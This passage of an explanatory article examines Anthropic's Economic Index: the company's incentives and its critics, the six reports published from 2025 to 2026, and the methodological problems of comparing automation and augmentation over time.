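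Amodei's range runs to 2030, so these findings do not refute his forecast, but they count against the faster end of it. They also count against what Anthropic told the White House in March 2025, when it expected "more visible, large-scale economic effects" to begin that year, because such effects do not seem to have appeared in jobs.

### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic measures the effects of a product it sells, chooses which figures to release and cites them when it lobbies governments. By early 2026 its coding tool alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, pointed out that this money came from automating the kind of work Amodei considers at risk.

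The data also have commercial uses. Clark said on Odd Lots that they help Anthropic notice areas where people may be avoiding Claude because it is weak, and popular uses that the company should keep improving. He considered informing policymakers and journalists more important.

Anthropic also benefits from the publicity. It gave the launch study to Axios as an exclusive, and in July 2026 it began an advertising campaign with the message that it "invites hard questions" about AI's impact on jobs and governance. Because the company presents itself to customers as candid about the dangers of AI, its candour alone cannot settle doubts about its motives.

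Some of the bluntest criticism comes from Brad Carson, who chairs a political spending group that Anthropic supports. Carson told Tiku that economists at AI companies are like someone who goes to work for the oil company Exxon, which would not let them write whatever they wanted about climate change. Former academics had sent Carson policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies.

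Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, worries that even researchers who have not joined a company may choose safer topics and recommendations if they think they might one day want a job at Anthropic.

Fewer experts on the Index are now independent of Anthropic. The economist Tyler Cowen, who called the work of Handa and colleagues a "very impressive paper" on his blog, later joined a council of economists that advises Anthropic on the Index's research agenda, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Anthropic Economic Advisory Council Offers Expertise*. Anton Korinek, who commented on the launch paper before publication, joined Anthropic in 2026 while on leave from his university. This is no reason to think that either was insincere about the paper, but both might otherwise have judged the company's work as outsiders.

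These critics have a good case about incentives but a much weaker one about the Index itself. Carson and Casper were discussing corporate research in general, and neither pointed to an Index finding that Anthropic had distorted or withheld. It also isn't obvious which results would serve the company, since reassuring figures might calm regulators and the public, while alarming ones would advertise the product's power.

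Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers and had commented on drafts of the launch paper, credited Anthropic with openly sharing data on how people use Claude. The company's announcement also included a prominent list of caveats. Despite their objections, Benzell and Fradkin valued the paper as descriptive work, which Fradkin said their profession "under-provides". Still, open data does not resolve the concern about selection, because outsiders can examine only what Anthropic has chosen to release.

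In answer to such doubts, Ganguli told Field that his team exists to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies would rather not publish, and that he shares them with both Anthropic's leadership and the public. According to Field, he does this because telling the truth is right, the stakes are high, and honesty builds trust with the public and policymakers. Building trust is a business interest as well as a principle, though that interest favours accuracy as long as outsiders have some chance of catching errors.

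The best evidence for Ganguli's claim would be findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The launch report contained few of these, but the company's later work contains more. In March 2026 its economists reported somewhat weaker job-finding rates among young workers in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. McCrory agreed on Odd Lots that an earlier hiring boom in the same occupations might make the result harder to interpret, and mentioned research that attributes the weakness to remote work instead. Even so, a company that only wanted to reassure people would have had good reason to leave the result out.

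Joe Weisenthal, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Clark whether the public should be comfortable with AI researchers in San Francisco deciding what it gets to know. Clark agreed that they should not be the only ones to decide, and said disclosure should eventually "be required by law". Without such a law, Anthropic could narrow the Index or stop publishing it if the results became awkward.

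## Whether the launch promises were kept, March 2025 to December 2026

At launch, Anthropic said it would "repeat many of the analyses above over time" and regularly release the results with their datasets. It also invited economists, policy experts and other researchers to give input. It said it expected to track how many of an occupation's tasks people use AI for and the ratio of automation to augmentation. The announcement contained no timetable. The only one came from Axios, which reported that Anthropic planned follow-ups every six months.

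### Six reports

| Published | Data from | What was new | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 (main analysis) | Use by task and occupation | Shares by task and by type of interaction |
| 27 March 2025 | 11 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | Use of the model's "extended thinking" mode | Automation and augmentation by task; 630 categories of use |
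| 15 September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Geography; business use through the API | Use by country and US state; API use by task |
| 15 January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | "Economic primitives", such as purpose and success | Primitives by task; regions within countries |
| 24 March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | "Learning curves": users' experience and choice of model | Updated usage data |
| 26 June 2026 | April and May 2026 | "Cadences": daily rhythms, outputs and a survey | Monthly usage data |

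Anthropic has published more often than every six months. The longest gap, from March to September 2025, was just under six months. The June 2026 report seems to be the latest in the numbered series.

The company also kept its promise about data. Each report came with files that anyone could download, and the files became much more detailed over time. Several researchers used the feedback form to ask for a breakdown of automation by task, and Anthropic (2025) released it in the second report, six weeks after the launch. The same release included categories drawn from the conversations, to cover uses that O\*NET's list of occupational tasks might miss, such as help with household plumbing.

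Comparing the files over time takes some work because Anthropic changed the layout in September 2025 and again in June 2026. The free software *aieconindex* (Coverdale, 2026) downloads the releases and compares them. Anthropic has not endorsed it.

### What the later reports added

The September 2025 report filled the launch paper's largest gap by covering businesses' use of Claude through the API. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Much of this difference comes from how the products work, since a company that has written a program to send invoices to Claude, for example, has no reason to discuss each one.

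Appel and colleagues also introduced a measure of how heavily each country uses Claude. They divided a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per person. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. More than half of India's use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

In the fourth report, Anthropic (2026) used the same measure to estimate how quickly US states were becoming more alike in their use. It assumed that every state's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, shrinks by the same proportion every three months. In the simplest estimate, 77% of the gap remained after three months, and at that rate nine tenths of it would close in a little over two years. With a method that allowed for random error in the data, 86–89% remained, and closing nine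 tenths of the gap would take about four to five years. Anthropic predicted roughly equal use across states in two to five years, but warned that its data covered only two points in time. With one more sample, it lengthened the estimate to five to nine years. The revision is a good reason to repeat the analysis and to be cautious about trends in any single report.

The January 2026 report also began to separate work from other uses. Claude classified 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. It judged that it had succeeded in 67% of all these conversations, and less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Anthropic checked the new measures against human judgement on only a small set of conversations, and considers them "directionally accurate" rather than exact.

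### Automation and augmentation over time

The ratio of automation to augmentation is the measure Anthropic most clearly undertook to follow. These are the shares on Claude.ai, using figures from the January 2026 report that count every conversation, including those Claude could not place in either group:

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch data | 41% | 56% | About 3% |
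| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 3.9% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 3.0% |

The launch paper's 57% for augmentation was slightly higher because it left out unclear conversations. Axios's *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) compared that figure with the new 52%, which made a fall of four percentage points look like five.

In March 2025 the split between automation and augmentation had hardly changed. The August figures looked like a turning point because automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Most of the rise in automation came from directive conversations, in which users hand over a whole task. The share of these conversations grew from 27% to 39%. Appel and colleagues suggested that the models had improved, that users had come to trust them more, or that different people were now using Claude.

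However, a newer Claude model had classified the August conversations. When Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model used in March, automation's share was 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, automation would still have exceeded augmentation only if the older model had left at least a tenth of the conversations unclassified, which is unlikely given the shares in the table. So people probably were delegating more than at the launch, but the finding that automation had overtaken augmentation seems to have depended on which model classified the conversations. The researchers disclosed the repeat analysis in a footnote but presented the crossover as a result in the main text.

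By November collaborative use had overtaken automation, whose share had fallen four points since August. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory of earlier conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It had also changed the classifier again, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the effects of such changes as modest, but the difference between classifiers in August was also four points.

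In the fifth report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026 and that automation in the API fell sharply. The API result is hard to interpret because Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code breaks one coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic's method treats each API request as a separate record, so businesses may have been delegating just as much as before.

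The main text of the June 2026 report does not give an overall split between automation and augmentation. Anthropic still classified conversations this way, but used the results mainly to compare people who answered its survey. The report is therefore less useful than the earlier ones for telling whether automation is rising.

The reports suggest that augmentation and automation have each made up roughly half of use on Claude.ai, with somewhat more automation in late 2025 than at the launch. Changes of a few percentage points between reports are weak evidence of a real shift in use.

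### Other obstacles to comparison

The classifier was only one of several things that changed:

- **Which conversations counted.** The launch paper removed conversations unrelated to occupational tasks. From March 2025 Anthropic kept them and removed only those that its safety filters had flagged. It reported similar results either way.
- **The time of year.** Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday.
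- **The users.** A rise in sign-ups around February 2026 brought more casual users, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.
- **The product.** The share of conversations about searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% between the second and third reports, probably because Claude had gained web search.

Computing's share of Claude.ai conversations fell from about 40% in March 2025 to 34% that November because coding was moving to the API, where computing's share was rising. Anyone who looked only at Claude.ai might have wrongly concluded that programmers were losing interest in Claude.

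The other measure Anthropic promised to follow was the depth of use within occupations. At the launch, 36% of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure in the two early 2026 reports was 49%, but it was cumulative. Because it included tasks that had appeared in earlier samples, it could not fall even if people started using Claude for fewer tasks.

Sample size can greatly affect Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. The company calculated from 100,000 conversations in late 2025 that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. When it repeated the exercise with a million conversations, many more rare tasks met the 15-conversation minimum for being counted. Including them all would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic instead raised the minimum to 200 and disclosed that it chose this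 threshold because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that either is right. Allowing for Claude's failures lowered the estimate to 1.2 points, or 1.0 using the API data.

Repeating the research has also led Anthropic to correct itself. In 2025 it had suggested that experienced, sophisticated users might automate more. The March 2026 report instead found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude and less likely to hand it over. Their conversations were also about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on what the analysis controlled for. Anthropic thinks they may have learned to use Claude better, but another possible explanation is that people who got poor results stopped using it.

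### When chats stopped being enough

The June 2026 report opened by acknowledging that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". More people were using Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude can work through long tasks by itself.

The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A writer who switched products might move from augmentation to automation in the statistics while publishing much the same posts. Claude Code sessions also scored 0.37 points higher on average on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work, and the rest came from differences in what they were making.

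Anthropic responded by sampling conversations continuously instead of for one week per report. This should make future reports easier to compare, because one unusual week will matter less, but the June figures are not a simple continuation of the earlier ones. Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output in chat and Cowork, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

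### From a research team to an economics department

The launch paper came from the Societal Impacts team, but economists gradually took over. Alex Tamkin, who had proposed the Index, shared the lead on the September 2025 report with Ruth Appel and the economist Peter McCrory. Tamkin was a secondary author in January 2026 and appeared only in the acknowledgements in March. By May the economists had their own web page, Anthropic's *Economic Research*. By November the team's page was Anthropic's *Economics*, which describes the Index as one part of a programme that also includes original studies and funding for outside researchers.

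Anthropic later added two initiatives related to the Index. On 27 June 2025 it launched the Economic Futures Program to support research and policy development on AI's economic effects. In March 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute, which it said would use information available only to the builders of advanced AI and "engage with workers and industries facing displacement".

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced the monthly Economic Index Survey, explaining that neither usage data nor employment statistics capture how people experience AI or what they expect from it. This was a considerable change, because the project's launch announcement had stressed that it did not survey people about their use of AI.

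The first results came from about 9,700 Claude users whose answers Anthropic could link to a sample of their sessions. Ten per cent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing theirs. People who used Claude in the most automated ways were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. The sample was far from representative, since only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing.

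Managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were presumably using Claude to write, analyse and code, which the Index classified under other occupations. This is strong evidence for critics' earlier warning that the launch paper's occupational labels do not show who is using Claude.

Since June the team has mostly published work outside the numbered series. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, AI agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Chat logs don't record jobs that companies never advertise, so these studies can find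 effects that the Index would miss. But they cover only Anthropic and its customers, so they can't show what is happening in the wider economy.

### Outside researchers

The best-known independent use of the data is a 2025 study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to augment their work. The analysis required the detailed breakdown that researchers had requested through the form. It also shows that the distinction between automation and augmentation can be useful to economists, despite objections to the labels.

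Yin and Ogut's reversed estimate is a reason to be cautious about such work, but they could find the problem only because Anthropic had released both consumer and business data. The open data has therefore led to new findings and to reasons to doubt some of them.

In spring 2026, Anthropic went further than it had promised by letting three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use. The groups were at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and each received aggregate results from roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's Societal Impacts team ran the pilot separately from the Index reports.

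The Stanford group found that in over half the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time, but that study relies on Claude's estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

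Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the studies only for user privacy, confidential information, content that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the vaguest of these grounds, since companies and critics often disagree about what is accurate. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study.

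The researchers could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on the public dataset WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and had not decided how far to expand it beyond the three groups it had chosen.

### Other companies and governments

Anthropic had hoped other AI companies would publish similar information, and some did. Microsoft published a study of Bing Copilot conversations in 2025. OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT on 15 September 2025, the same day as the Index's third report. That study found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic and Microsoft have both found that people in poorer countries use AI relatively more for education.

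It is much harder to show that the Index caused any of this. Researchers had already analysed Bing Copilot conversations before the Index existed, and OpenAI and Microsoft had their own reasons to study their customers.

The evidence on governments is weaker still. In July 2026, Anthropic let users query the Index's data inside Claude and said the data had been useful to "researchers, journalists, and policymakers" (Anthropic, 2026). This is the company's own claim and does not link the data to any particular decision, so it cannot show an effect on policy.

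The Index could be credited with changing a government survey, forecast or programme only if a statistical agency or ministry said it had made the change because of the Index's data. New official statistics on AI would not be enough. Anthropic asked the US government in March 2025 to add questions about AI to its surveys, but the Census Bureau had been asking businesses whether they used AI since 2023.
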